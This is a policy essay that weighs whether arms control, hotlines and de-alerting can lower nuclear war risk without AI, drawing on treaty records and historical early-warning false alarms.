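# Whether Lowering the Risk of Nuclear War Requires Advanced AI or Only Arms Control

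## How a nuclear war could start, and what "needed" and "suffices" mean

Nuclear risk reduction means making the use of nuclear weapons less likely for as long as the weapons exist. Nine states have them: China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) reported in 2025 that all nine are modernising their forces and some are enlarging them. Since the early 1960s, governments have tried to reduce the danger with treaties that cap arsenals, inspections that verify those caps, hotlines between capitals and rules that slow a launch.

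More recently, some people have proposed using artificial intelligence (AI) to lower the risk of nuclear war. They argue that it could check compliance with treaties more closely, detect attacks more reliably and advise leaders better in a crisis, and some of them count this as a reason to build more capable AI despite its dangers. Opponents reply that older tools, such as arms control, can lower the risk more safely, and that AI may itself make nuclear war more likely. Part of the disagreement depends on how a nuclear war would begin, because a measure that prevents a war from starting one way may not prevent it from starting another way.

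### Four routes to nuclear war

Wan's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, 2019) sorts nuclear use into four kinds: use under a state's declared policy, escalation from a crisis or conflict, unauthorised use, and accidental use. It counts a launch in response to a false alarm as an accident. But a leader who fires on a false alarm gives a deliberate order based on wrong information, and the remedies differ from those for a faulty weapon or a rebellious officer, so false alarms should be treated as a separate route to nuclear war. Use under declared policy then counts as deliberate attack, and unauthorised and accidental use can be grouped together.

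A government may launch a nuclear attack on purpose, as the United States did in August 1945 when it destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Unlike Japan then, most of today's likely targets could retaliate with nuclear weapons, so the motives would probably differ. A government that expects a nuclear attack within hours may see a pre-emptive strike on the enemy's weapons as its best option, and one that is losing a conventional war may use nuclear weapons to halt the enemy's advance. Strategists call it crisis stability when neither side in a crisis gains by striking first.

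Fighting can also turn nuclear through inadvertent escalation, when someone takes a step without meaning it to have that result. The best-known near miss came during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, when the US Navy dropped depth charges and hand grenades to signal Soviet submarines to surface. One captain ordered his crew to ready a nuclear torpedo, which the Americans did not know was on board, and by some accounts held back only after consulting his officers. A modern case would probably involve equipment that conventional and nuclear forces share. Some satellites and command links serve both, so a cyberattack on such a satellite in a conventional war could look like an attempt to disable the victim's nuclear deterrent.

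A false alarm can lead a government to retaliate against an attack that is not happening. In September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported one American missile and, within seconds, four more. Lieutenant-Colonel Stanislav Petrov had no time to check the system, so he relied on instinct and reported the alert as false. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered a satellite's false warning.

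Finally, a weapon may go off without a valid order. During the attempted coup of August 1991, plotters cut the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, off from the outside world for about 72 hours, and civilian control of the Soviet arsenal lapsed as a result. Loyal officers reportedly disabled the briefcase through which he could authorise a launch. In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, a study for the US State Department, McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023) call the underlying design problem the "always/never" dilemma. Nuclear forces must always carry out a valid order and must never fire or detonate without one. The systems for meeting these two requirements are so tightly linked that they can interact in unplanned ways and make an accident more likely.

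These routes can combine, since a crisis puts forces on edge and makes a false alarm more believable. McDonnell and colleagues assume that the most likely paths to nuclear use run through a major conventional war. If they are right, a better sensor that prevents a repeat of 1983 in peacetime removes only a small part of the danger. Peczeli (2023) finds that the paths still fall into largely the same categories as four decades ago, though their relative weight has changed. SIPRI (2026) adds that escalation paths are growing more numerous and less predictable. Both can be true, because new weapons and sensors create more paths within the same categories.

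### The measures on offer

Arms control consists of agreed limits on weapons and ways to check that states comply with them. A treaty may cap the number of deployed warheads or missiles, as New START did for the United States and Russia until it ended in February 2026. The checking, called verification, relies on inspections, data exchanges and satellite observation.

"Non-AI measures" is a better name for the whole group than "arms control", because hotlines and launch rules don't limit any weapons. *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Opatowski, 2026) draws on more than 100 official documents to catalogue the risk-reduction measures that states proposed between 2015 and 2024. Hotlines are permanent links between leaders or military commands for use in emergencies. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on theirs in 1963. States can also notify each other in advance, for instance at least 24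 hours before a ballistic missile test, so that nobody mistakes the test for an attack.

De-alerting means changing forces or procedures so that weapons take longer to launch. A state might store warheads apart from missiles, or give up launch on warning, the practice of firing after sensors report an attack but before the warheads land. A missile takes roughly 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and in that time officers must assess the warning, leaders must decide and crews must act. De-alerting removes the option of a quick launch, which relieves much of this time pressure. Critics object, as Wan notes, that lower readiness weakens deterrence and could tempt an enemy to strike first.

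The proposals for AI fall mainly under verification, early warning and decision support. In verification, software could search satellite images for undeclared launchers or compare sensor readings with what a state has declared. In early warning, it could combine radar and satellite data during an attack, or notice preparations days ahead, such as odd vehicle movements around a nuclear depot. McDonnell and colleagues cite a case from 1962, when at least 36 hours passed between an American U-2 aircraft photographing Soviet forces in Cuba and senior officials hearing of it. Faster image analysis might have shortened that delay. Decision support software sorts information, assesses a situation or proposes options, but leaves the choice to people.

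| Measure | Route it could affect | How it could lower the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty limits and verification | Deliberate attack | Caps and checks make it harder to build a force for a disarming first strike in secret |
| De-alerting | False alarm; unauthorised or accidental launch | Leaders have time to test a warning, and a launch takes more physical steps |
| Hotlines and notification | Inadvertent escalation; false alarm | One side can ask the other about an ambiguous event, or knows of it beforehand |
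| AI in verification | Deliberate attack, by way of the treaty it supports | Inspectors find violations sooner, or states accept limits they would otherwise distrust |
| AI in early warning | False alarm; deliberate surprise attack | Fewer mistaken alerts, and earlier notice of real preparations |
| AI in decision support | Inadvertent escalation; false alarm | Leaders see more options and likely enemy reactions before they act |

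Each of the AI uses addresses a route to war that at least one older measure also addresses, so people can argue about whether one could replace the other. Each use could also make war more likely. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, expects that AI in early warning could give leaders more time to decide and to de-escalate, but warns that it could also report attacks that aren't happening, because developers have very little data from real nuclear crises to train it on. McDonnell and colleagues list longer decision time among the benefits of AI and shorter decision time among its harms. If all sides use AI to act faster, each may have less time to decide than before.

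The older measures are not certain to help either. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, argues that analysts often do not know whether a proposed step, such as cutting arsenals, would lower or raise the overall risk. Smaller arsenals would make the worst possible war less destructive, which might make a war more likely.

### Specialised and advanced AI

"AI" covers very different things in this debate. Specialised AI is machine learning built for one task, such as finding missile launchers in satellite images. Advanced AI means general-purpose systems at or beyond the frontier of 2026, including future systems that match or exceed experts at most intellectual work. Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, drew a similar line between "narrow AI", which follows written rules or sorts data by learned patterns,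 and "artificial general intelligence", which they said was widely thought to be a decade or two from maturity. General-purpose models have advanced a great deal since then, but the distinction is still useful.

The distinction between specialised and general systems matters because a benefit is a reason to build only the kind of system that delivers it. If an existing image classifier already finds mobile launchers well enough for treaty inspectors, its success is a reason to use that classifier, but not to train a more general system with wider abilities and dangers. Most of the risk-reducing uses that McDonnell and colleagues describe are narrow: software that monitors networks for intruders, biometric locks on weapon stores, and tools that spot defective parts. To argue from these uses for advanced AI, someone would have to show that a more general system does these jobs enough better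 to matter, or does some other useful job that no specialised tool can do.

Evidence of harm also applies mainly to the kind of AI that was tested. If a chatbot recommends escalation in a simulated crisis, that is a reason to keep chatbots away from leaders in a crisis, but it is not much evidence that a program that counts missile silos is dangerous.

### What the two claims assert

"Needed" and "suffices" have no clear meaning without a target level of risk that is low enough to accept. Let *T* be that target, expressed as a yearly probability of nuclear war. Let *R(p)* be the yearly probability that would remain if states carried out a package of measures *p*, including any nuclear risk the measures themselves create. The claims then mean the following.

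- Arms control suffices at *T* if *R(p)* ≤ *T* for at least one feasible package *p* of non-AI measures.
- AI is needed at *T* if *R(p)* > *T* for every feasible package *p* of non-AI measures, and *R(q)* ≤ *T* for at least one feasible package *q* that includes AI.

The claims cannot both be true, because the second includes the denial of the first, but they can both be false. Suppose, with invented figures, that the risk today is 1% a year, that the best feasible package without AI would cut it to 0.5%, and that the best package with AI would cut it to 0.3%. At a target of 0.6%, arms control suffices and AI is not needed, though AI would still be useful because it would cut the risk by a further 0.2 percentage points. At a target of 0.4%, AI is needed. At 0.2%, neither claim holds, because no feasible package meets the target. The extreme case is a target of zero, which Scouras doubts would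 be reached even if every nuclear weapon disappeared.

The choice of target depends partly on the time span considered. At a constant annual risk of 0.5%, the chance of at least one nuclear war within a century is about 39%, compared with about 26% at 0.3%. A risk that looks tolerable for the length of one treaty may therefore look reckless over several generations. Nobody knows the current annual risk, and published estimates differ enormously, so in practice the debate is about which measures raise or lower it, and roughly by how much.

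"Feasible" is also ambiguous, since it can mean technically possible or likely to be adopted. If it means technically possible, the case that AI is not needed is very strong. Governments could take every missile off alert or dismantle most of their warheads without new technology, and AI would be needed only if the target were too demanding for even those drastic steps to meet. If it means likely to be adopted, fewer non-AI measures qualify. Opatowski found that the measure nuclear powers most often propose for the operation of their forces is de-targeting, a promise not to aim missiles at one another, while calls for de-alerting come more often from states without nuclear weapons. In 2023, 122 states voted for a United Nations General Assembly resolution in favour of steps including de-alerting, but the vote does not oblige any nuclear power to act. The Global Challenges Foundation cautions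 that practical steps against escalation will not by themselves resolve the underlying tensions or end arms racing, so even a widely adopted package might miss a demanding target.

The chosen meaning has to apply to both AI and arms control. Comparing an AI system that might work in principle with a treaty that must get through today's politics makes AI look indispensable. The opposite mistake is to compare ideal disarmament with AI as hurried militaries would actually install it. Adopting AI can also be difficult. A government can improve its early warning alone, but it needs a rival's consent to put sensors inside the rival's weapon stores.

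A government may refuse to adopt a treaty because it fears undetected cheating. If AI removed that fear by improving image analysis, the treaty would become feasible. AI could then be needed to reduce the risk, even though almost all of the reduction came from the treaty.

Even if AI is needed to reach some target, it doesn't follow that anyone should build it, because *R(p)* measures only the risk of nuclear war. Advanced AI may carry other dangers, and the cut in nuclear risk would have to outweigh them. Any proposal to use AI therefore raises four questions.

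1. Does this use of AI lower the risk of nuclear war, and along which route? Technical accuracy is not enough if leaders misread the output or a rival reacts to it by readying its forces.
2. Could a non-AI measure do the same? If the trouble with false alarms is haste, giving up launch on warning might help as much as a better sensor.
3. Would states adopt that measure? A superior alternative that the nuclear powers keep refusing leaves room for an inferior one they would accept.
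4. What risk does the AI add? The answer has to include new errors, new targets for hackers and threats to the other side's weapons, and, where the proposal depends on advanced AI, the dangers of building it.

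## The record of treaties and hotlines

The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, kept their long-range nuclear forces under agreed limits for most of the period from 1972 to February 2026. They checked each other's compliance with satellites, inspectors and lists they exchanged, using methods designed long before machine learning could analyze satellite images. Their record is the best available evidence of what arms control can do without AI.

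### What the treaties limited and how the two sides checked

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in 1969 and produced two agreements in 1972. Both relied entirely on "national technical means", the satellites, radars and other intelligence tools that each side runs for itself (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*). The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country two defensive sites with up to 100 interceptors at each, and a later protocol reduced this to one site. The limits were meant to keep both countries open to retaliation, since a country with strong defences might hope to strike first and shoot down the surviving missiles fired in return. The companion agreement, SALT I, barred the construction of new launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles.

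SALT I limited launchers, though, and both countries were learning to put several warheads on one missile, so they added warheads without adding launchers. SALT II, which the two leaders signed in 1979, closed part of that gap by limiting the number of missiles with multiple warheads. The United States never ratified it, because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan later that year. Each government agreed to keep to its terms as long as the other did, and the arrangement lasted until the mid-1980s. World stockpiles kept growing and peaked at roughly 70,000 warheads in 1986.

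The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 was the first to abolish a whole class of weapon. The two sides destroyed nearly 2,700 ground-launched missiles by 1991, and each let the other's inspectors onto its missile bases to watch. Inspectors also permanently monitored the gates of one missile factory in each country. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) built on these checks with a 74-page inspection protocol. Mayhew and colleagues call the treaty's verification rules by far the most detailed up to that time.

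| Agreement | In effect | Main limit on each side | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I | 1972–1977 | No new launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles | National technical means |
| SALT II | Signed 1979, never ratified | 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, falling to 2,250 | National technical means |
| INF Treaty | 1988–2019 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | National technical means, on-site inspections, factory monitoring and data exchange |
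| START I | 1994–2009 | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers | As for INF, under more detailed rules |
| Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty | 2003–2011 | 1,700 to 2,200 warheads | None of its own; the parties relied on START I |
| New START | 2011–2026 | 1,550 deployed warheads; 700 deployed missiles and bombers | Inspections, notifications and data exchange |

The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2017) describes New START's checks as cheaper and simpler than those of START I, but they followed the same pattern. Each country gave the other a list of its missiles, bombers, launchers and bases, with a unique identifier for every missile and bomber, and updated the list every six months. Between updates, it notified the other of events such as the movement of a weapon or a test flight. The U.S. State Department counted 43 types of notification. Inspectors checked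 the list against the weapons themselves. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2017), each side could make 18 inspections a year, during which its inspectors might count the warheads on a particular missile.

Inspectors did not have to see everything, because the system tracked each weapon from the day it was first recorded until it was destroyed or converted. A country that cheated would have had to keep a false history consistent through years of notifications, satellite passes and surprise inspections. By February 2023 the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications.

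The treaties did not count every warhead. New START counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. Mayhew and colleagues note that the treaties also left out warheads in storage, on the reasoning that a stored warhead can't take part in a surprise first strike. A country could therefore stay within its limit and still keep thousands of warheads in reserve.

### Did the treaties lower the risk?

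The world now has roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, less than a fifth of the peak, but the treaties may not have lowered the risk of war, because better relations could have produced both the treaties and the lower risk. The sequence of events in the 1980s fits that account quite well. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared in 1985 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", two years before they signed the INF Treaty. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits the declaration with helping to create the conditions for that treaty and for START I.

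Governments also made large cuts without a treaty. In the autumn of 1991 President George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev each pledged to withdraw most of their short-range nuclear weapons. The pledges were not binding and included no inspections. Thousands of warheads had left service by the time START I took effect in December 1994.

One test of whether a treaty changed anything is whether its ceiling forced anyone to cut. By that test, New START's record is mixed. According to U.S. State Department figures, the United States had 1,737 deployed warheads in March 2012 and Russia had 1,492. Russia was already below the ceiling of 1,550, six years before the deadline for meeting it. The United States had to cut, and by March 2023 it had 1,419 deployed warheads, 131 fewer than the treaty allowed. The ceiling may have stopped Russia from building back up, but we can't observe what Russia would have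 done without it.

Treaty limits have also held after relations soured, which is evidence that they do more than reflect goodwill. The United States and the Soviet Union went on observing SALT II for several years after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and New START inspections continued for six years after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. When Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, a year into its full-scale war in Ukraine, it stopped exchanging data and continued to refuse inspections, but said it would still respect the treaty's central limits.

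The INF Treaty is perhaps the clearest case, because its end changed governments' behavior within weeks. It lapsed on 2 August 2019, and sixteen days later the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty would have prohibited. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Similarly, the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002 and began placing interceptors in Alaska two years later.

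One weakness of such cases is that governments tend to leave a treaty when they already want what it forbids. The United States had accused Russia for years of developing a banned missile before withdrawing from the INF Treaty. Treaties seem to restrain a government for as long as it values the treaty more than the weapon. That restraint can last through years of hostility, but it weakens as the incentive to build the weapon grows.

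Even if treaties cut arsenals, they may not have cut the risk of war, and Scouras questions whether smaller arsenals make war less likely. The absence of nuclear war since 1972 is only weak evidence that treaties reduced the risk. If, to use invented figures, the yearly risk would have been 1% without treaties and treaties halved it, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for the 53 years from 1972 to the end of New START would have been about 77% with the treaties and 59% without them. Nuclear war would probably have been avoided either way, and that outcome was only 1.3 times as likely with the treaties.

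The better argument that treaties lower risk is about which weapons they remove. A missile in a silo with ten warheads is an attractive target, because an attacker can destroy all ten by aiming two warheads at it. If every missile carries a single warhead, the attacker uses two to destroy one, and striking first leaves it worse off. START II, which Bush and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, signed in 1993, would have banned multiple warheads on land-based intercontinental missiles for this reason. It had the clearest claim of any treaty to improve crisis stability, but the two countries never brought it into force, and Russia renounced it as soon as the United States left the ABM Treaty.

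### What the treaties left alone

The treaties mainly addressed the risk of a deliberate nuclear attack. None of them changed how quickly either side could launch. A country with 1,550 deployed warheads can respond to a false alarm just as fast as a country with 6,000, and its response would still kill tens of millions of people. The fall in warhead numbers since 1986 has done little to change the risk of a mistaken launch unless it also changed how forces operate.

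The treaties also bound only two countries. START I helped reduce the number of nuclear states, because Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine joined it after the Soviet collapse and gave up the weapons on their soil. But it did not restrain countries outside it. India, Pakistan and North Korea all tested nuclear weapons while START I was in force. China's arsenal grew from between 100 and 200 warheads in 2006 to more than 600 in 2026, according to SIPRI figures that the Spanish public broadcaster RTVE cites in *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo sobre "los riesgos nucleares"* (2026).

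The treaties also had a gap in their coverage of new technology. The Congressional Research Service notes that New START did not limit American missile defence programmes, which Russia has long regarded as a threat to its ability to retaliate.

### Hotlines and risk reduction centres

Hotlines address a different danger, that one side misreads what the other is doing. During the Cuban missile crisis, a letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took about half a day to reach President John F. Kennedy. Two days later, because the usual channels were too slow, Khrushchev announced on Moscow radio that he would withdraw the missiles. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to install a direct teleprinter link. They chose text instead of voice so that each side could translate carefully and keep a record.

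The hotline was useful during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, the US Navy sent aircraft towards it from a carrier in the Mediterranean. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were going only to investigate the attack. Without the message, Soviet commanders might have concluded that the United States was entering the war.

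In 1987 the two countries added Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which handle routine notifications around the clock. More than 2,200 New START notifications passed through them in roughly the first year of the treaty. This volume is useful in itself because daily exchanges show both sides that the line works and that someone will read their messages. The European Council on Foreign Relations, in *From declaration to feasibility*, reports that American officials used the centres on 11 September 2001 to reassure the Kremlin that US forces were not preparing to act against Russia. The two countries still carry out a range of older risk-reduction measures, even though New START has ended. They also kept up some contact through the war in Ukraine, which suggests that this kind of agreement can survive political conditions that end a treaty.

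A hotline between capitals connects leaders, but the dangerous decision may lie with someone else, and no engineering can remove that limit. In October 1962 Washington sent Moscow a description of the signals it would use to make submarines surface, but Soviet submarine commanders later said they never received it. A hotline would have carried the description to Moscow faster, but would not have relayed it to the captain with the nuclear torpedo.

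A hotline also works only if the other side answers. The American and Chinese defence ministries have had a telephone link since 2008. Kurt Campbell, who coordinated White House policy on Asia, said in 2021 that the few times Americans had used the hotline, it had rung for hours in empty rooms. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the US defence secretary asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, and China declined.

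This may be deliberate policy as well as slow bureaucracy. Some Chinese analysts compare crisis channels to seat belts that encourage a driver to speed. On that view, a reliable hotline would make the United States bolder about sending ships and aircraft close to China's coast, and the lack of one keeps it cautious. The argument has some logic, but it requires both sides to be sure that a crisis will stay limited without communication, and the Cuban missile crisis gives little support for that.

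Direct communication is of limited use if neither side believes the other. In October 2022 the Russian defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, called several Western counterparts to say that Ukraine was planning to use a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive packed with radioactive material. The United States, Britain and France jointly rejected the claim as false and warned Russia not to use it as a pretext for escalation. The calls let the three governments deliver that warning directly, but could not persuade either side that the other was telling the truth.

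Relations between India and Pakistan show most of these limits. Their military operations chiefs have had a hotline since 1971. When India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan in March 2022, Pakistan complained that India had not immediately used the hotline to notify it. In May 2025 the two countries fought for four days after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. The conflict quickly escalated to Indian airstrikes deep inside Pakistan, according to Perry World House (2026), a research institute at the University of Pennsylvania.

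On the afternoon of 10 May the Pakistani operations chief called his Indian counterpart on the hotline, and they agreed to stop firing that evening. Both governments had already decided they wanted a ceasefire. American officials claimed credit for that decision, but India disputed their claim. The hotline had not prevented India's airstrikes, and probably could not have, because India launched them deliberately and neither side had misread the other.

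CATALINK, a proposal from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, aims to fix the technical weaknesses of existing hotlines. Most of these join two countries and depend on networks that cyberattacks or nuclear explosions could disable. CATALINK would link many nuclear-armed states through simple devices that send short authenticated messages and can switch between several ways of transmitting them. The designers favour open-source hardware and software so that each government could inspect the equipment instead of trusting a rival's.

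Such a network would help most in a crisis among three or more countries, where a chain of two-way calls is slow and can cause confusion. It might also carry messages after an attack had begun, when leaders would urgently need to agree to stop. The network would not need AI, but a government that refuses to answer its present hotline could ignore this one too.

### The position in late 2026

New START broke down in stages, and nothing in the sequence suggests that the checks had failed technically. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START* reports that Russia barred inspectors in August 2022, citing difficulties over its own access to American sites. A meeting that might have settled the dispute was due in Cairo that November but never took place. Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023, and the United States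 later withheld its own data and notifications in return.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. The Russian president, Vladimir Putin, had offered to keep observing its central limits while the two countries worked out a replacement, but President Donald Trump turned the offer down. His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called for a new kind of arms control that would include China. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned reports of a "handshake deal" to do nothing drastic for six months, which have since passed. No agreement now constrains the two largest arsenals, for the first time since 1972. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* anticipated this and estimated that each country could add hundreds of warheads to its existing missiles and bombers.

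Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), most countries have renounced nuclear weapons and five nuclear powers have promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The treaty remains in force, and its members hold a review conference about every five years. The 2026 conference ended on 22 May without an agreed outcome, as the previous two had. According to Perry World House, the chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles and still could not get consensus.

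On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. Their joint declaration repeated the Reagan-Gorbachev sentence and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, reported that the declaration gave no time frame and no commitment to reduce arsenals, and that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply. The five NPT nuclear powers had made the same pledge in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, so the wording by itself is poor evidence that relations have improved.

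At the meeting, Xi raised the idea of mechanisms for crisis communication, according to a *Responsible Statecraft* analysis that Lebanon24 summarised in *تعهّد نووي يجمع ترامب وشي وبوتين... لكن هل يتحوّل إلى اتفاق؟*, although the declaration did not set any up. Even raising the subject is a change for China's government, which has often left hotline calls unanswered.

Little has followed so far. RTVE reported on 20 November that Sergei Ryabkov, the Russian deputy foreign minister, saw no basis for expecting negotiations soon. In late November Yuri Ushakov, a Kremlin aide, said that diplomats would keep working on the subject but that no three-way consultations were planned, the Russian site Life.ru reported in *Ушаков*. *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), in the Arms Control Association's December issue, still found no two-way or three-way negotiations under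 way.

### Has the method failed, or have governments stopped using it?

Perry World House doubts that the Cold War model can be adapted to three nuclear peers with unresolved disputes in several regions, and warns that domestic politics could prevent negotiations or make a treaty harder to carry out. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) links China's reluctance to join a treaty to the size of its arsenal. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000. An equal ceiling would either let China multiply its arsenal or require the other two to make cuts they have never seriously considered.

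Negotiating limits among three countries creates a problem that did not arise between two. Suppose Russia insists on as many warheads as the United States, and the United States insists on as many as Russia and China combined. Both demands can be met only if China has none. Governments don't state their demands so crudely, and a country can deter two rivals without matching their combined total. But concern about China's build-up was one reason Washington did not want to extend the old limits, so some version of the problem already exists.

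The Arms Control Association takes the second view. Its executive director, Daryl Kimball, argues that Trump repeatedly squandered opportunities, and he proposes that all five NPT nuclear powers freeze the size of their forces while the United States and Russia return to talks. The European Council on Foreign Relations cites the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis as saying that China is unlikely to deploy more than 700 missiles and bombers, New START's limit, even if it filled every launcher it has. A shared ceiling of 700 might therefore not constrain China, though it could be unstable without verification.

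The same article suggests smaller steps. China already has an agreement with Russia on notifying missile launches, and it voluntarily gave the United States and others advance notice of its Pacific missile tests in 2024 and 2026. A three-way agreement would make such notice mandatory, and a Chinese risk reduction centre would receive the messages.

For the United States and Russia, the evidence better supports the view that arms control is enough. Their limits worked for decades, outlasted several crises, and were still on offer when Washington declined to prolong them. A later government could reverse that decision. For China, the record does not strongly support either view. The three governments have never formally negotiated three-way limits, so such limits are untested. China's consistent refusal to discuss them is a reason for pessimism about the next few years.

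Better detection would not have saved the treaties that ended. The United States was confident that it had caught Russia breaking the INF Treaty, but the two sides could not agree on what to do about it. New START ended because of the war in Ukraine and the rise of China. The case for using AI in verification is stronger for agreements that don't exist yet, especially where governments don't want inspectors near their most secret weapons. Governments would still have to want such an agreement before AI could help verify it.

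## False alarms, launch rules and AI in early warning

Early-warning systems have several times reported nuclear attacks that were not happening, and officers have had only minutes to find the mistake. These false alarms are the main historical evidence on whether better software would do more to prevent a nuclear war started by mistake than launch rules that allow more time to decide.

After a run of American false alarms, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) explained to the US Senate how the system worked. Infrared satellites detected the heat of a missile's motor shortly after launch, and ground radars later tracked the missile itself. The two kinds of sensor detect different physical effects, so an event that causes a false alarm in one is unlikely to cause one in the other. Computers at the North American Aerospace Defense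 Command (NORAD) in Colorado analysed the data and sent the results to the Pentagon, to a reserve command post and to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles.

Officers handled a suspicious signal in up to three stages. Duty officers first compared their data in a "missile display conference". If doubt remained, a "threat assessment conference" brought in senior commanders, and a "missile attack conference" would have included the president. Officers held 78 display conferences about possible threats to North America in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980. Only four events in 1979 and 1980 led to a threat assessment conference, and none led to a missile attack conference.

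### Four false alarms

Shortly before 9 a.m. on 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and the reserve command post falsely showed a massive Soviet attack. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright 2015) describes the pattern as unmistakably that of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and missiles. According to Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, at least ten fighters took off, and the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war took off without him.

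NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow passed into the live warning display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, and the event is still known as the training tape incident. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which accompanies a set of declassified records, calls that account a distortion.

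Officers caught the error by checking sensor data. Defence Secretary Harold Brown explained this to President Jimmy Carter in a memorandum, which Odom forwarded within the White House in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). SAC and the Pentagon received some sensor data directly, and within a minute their officers saw that it contradicted NORAD's display. The display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but the radars were tracking none and the satellites had detected no launches. Brown wrote that officers dismissed the attack in under six minutes; *November 9, 1979*, a short Air Force history, gives eight. He also wrote that no nuclear forces went on higher alert, whereas Forden says that Minuteman missile crews received a preliminary warning. Both accounts can be true if the crews received the warning but no order to act on it.

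The sensors made no mistake in 1979, so better detection software would not have helped. Automatically comparing the sensor data with the main display would have exposed the contradiction at once, but a simple rule can do that without machine learning. NORAD's remedy was a separate test site, which cost $16 million according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor. A rule against launching for the first half hour after a warning would have ensured that the error could not cause a missile launch.

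The next serious alarm came seven months later. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, the display at SAC showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. SAC's duty controller still sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and later the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched ones.

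The fault lay in the link between the command posts. To check that the lines were working, NORAD continuously sent them a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent integrated circuit was randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s. Officers quickly grew suspicious because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no plausible plan of attack and the command posts were seeing different numbers. Three days later NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. This set off another false alarm, and SAC's crews had to start their engines again.

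Software could have caught this error, and NORAD soon added a cyclic redundancy check, a short code computed from the contents of a message, so that a changed digit would produce a mismatch. It also stopped using the attack format for line checks. SAC's duty officer had been under orders to alert the bomber force at any indication of attack. SAC changed those instructions so that the officer would usually compare NORAD's message with the direct sensor data first.

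SAC started the bombers' engines so that the aircraft could escape an attack, and it would have done so even if missiles had been slower to launch. A country that has given up quick launch depends even more on such precautions. They carry some risk, since the other side may detect them and raise its own alert. When journalists asked whether this could cause a chain reaction, an unnamed American official would only express hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

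Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, recounted that the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, got a call at three in the morning from his military assistant, William Odom, who said that 2,200 missiles were coming. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive places the incident in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) places it in June 1980, which better fits the hour of the call.

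The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 began with a sensor error. The new Oko satellites watched American missile fields at a shallow angle so that a rising missile would stand out against black space. This angle also made sunlit clouds less likely to look like launches. But shortly after midnight, Moscow time, the sun, a satellite and the missile fields lined up in a way that maximized the sunlight reaching the sensor from high clouds. The system had been in service for only about a year, so this may have been the first such alignment. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) note in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that the alarm came at a time of high tension, when the United States was preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe.

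Petrov, who reported the alert as false, later said that nobody would start a war with only five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellites, and Physics Today adds that ground radar, which he thought more reliable, showed nothing unusual. These were good reasons, but the first depended on the false alarm happening to show so few missiles. Forden notes that if the glint had looked like hundreds of launches, the Soviet Union might have fired. However, Petrov had no power to launch missiles himself, and officers above him could have checked the alert.

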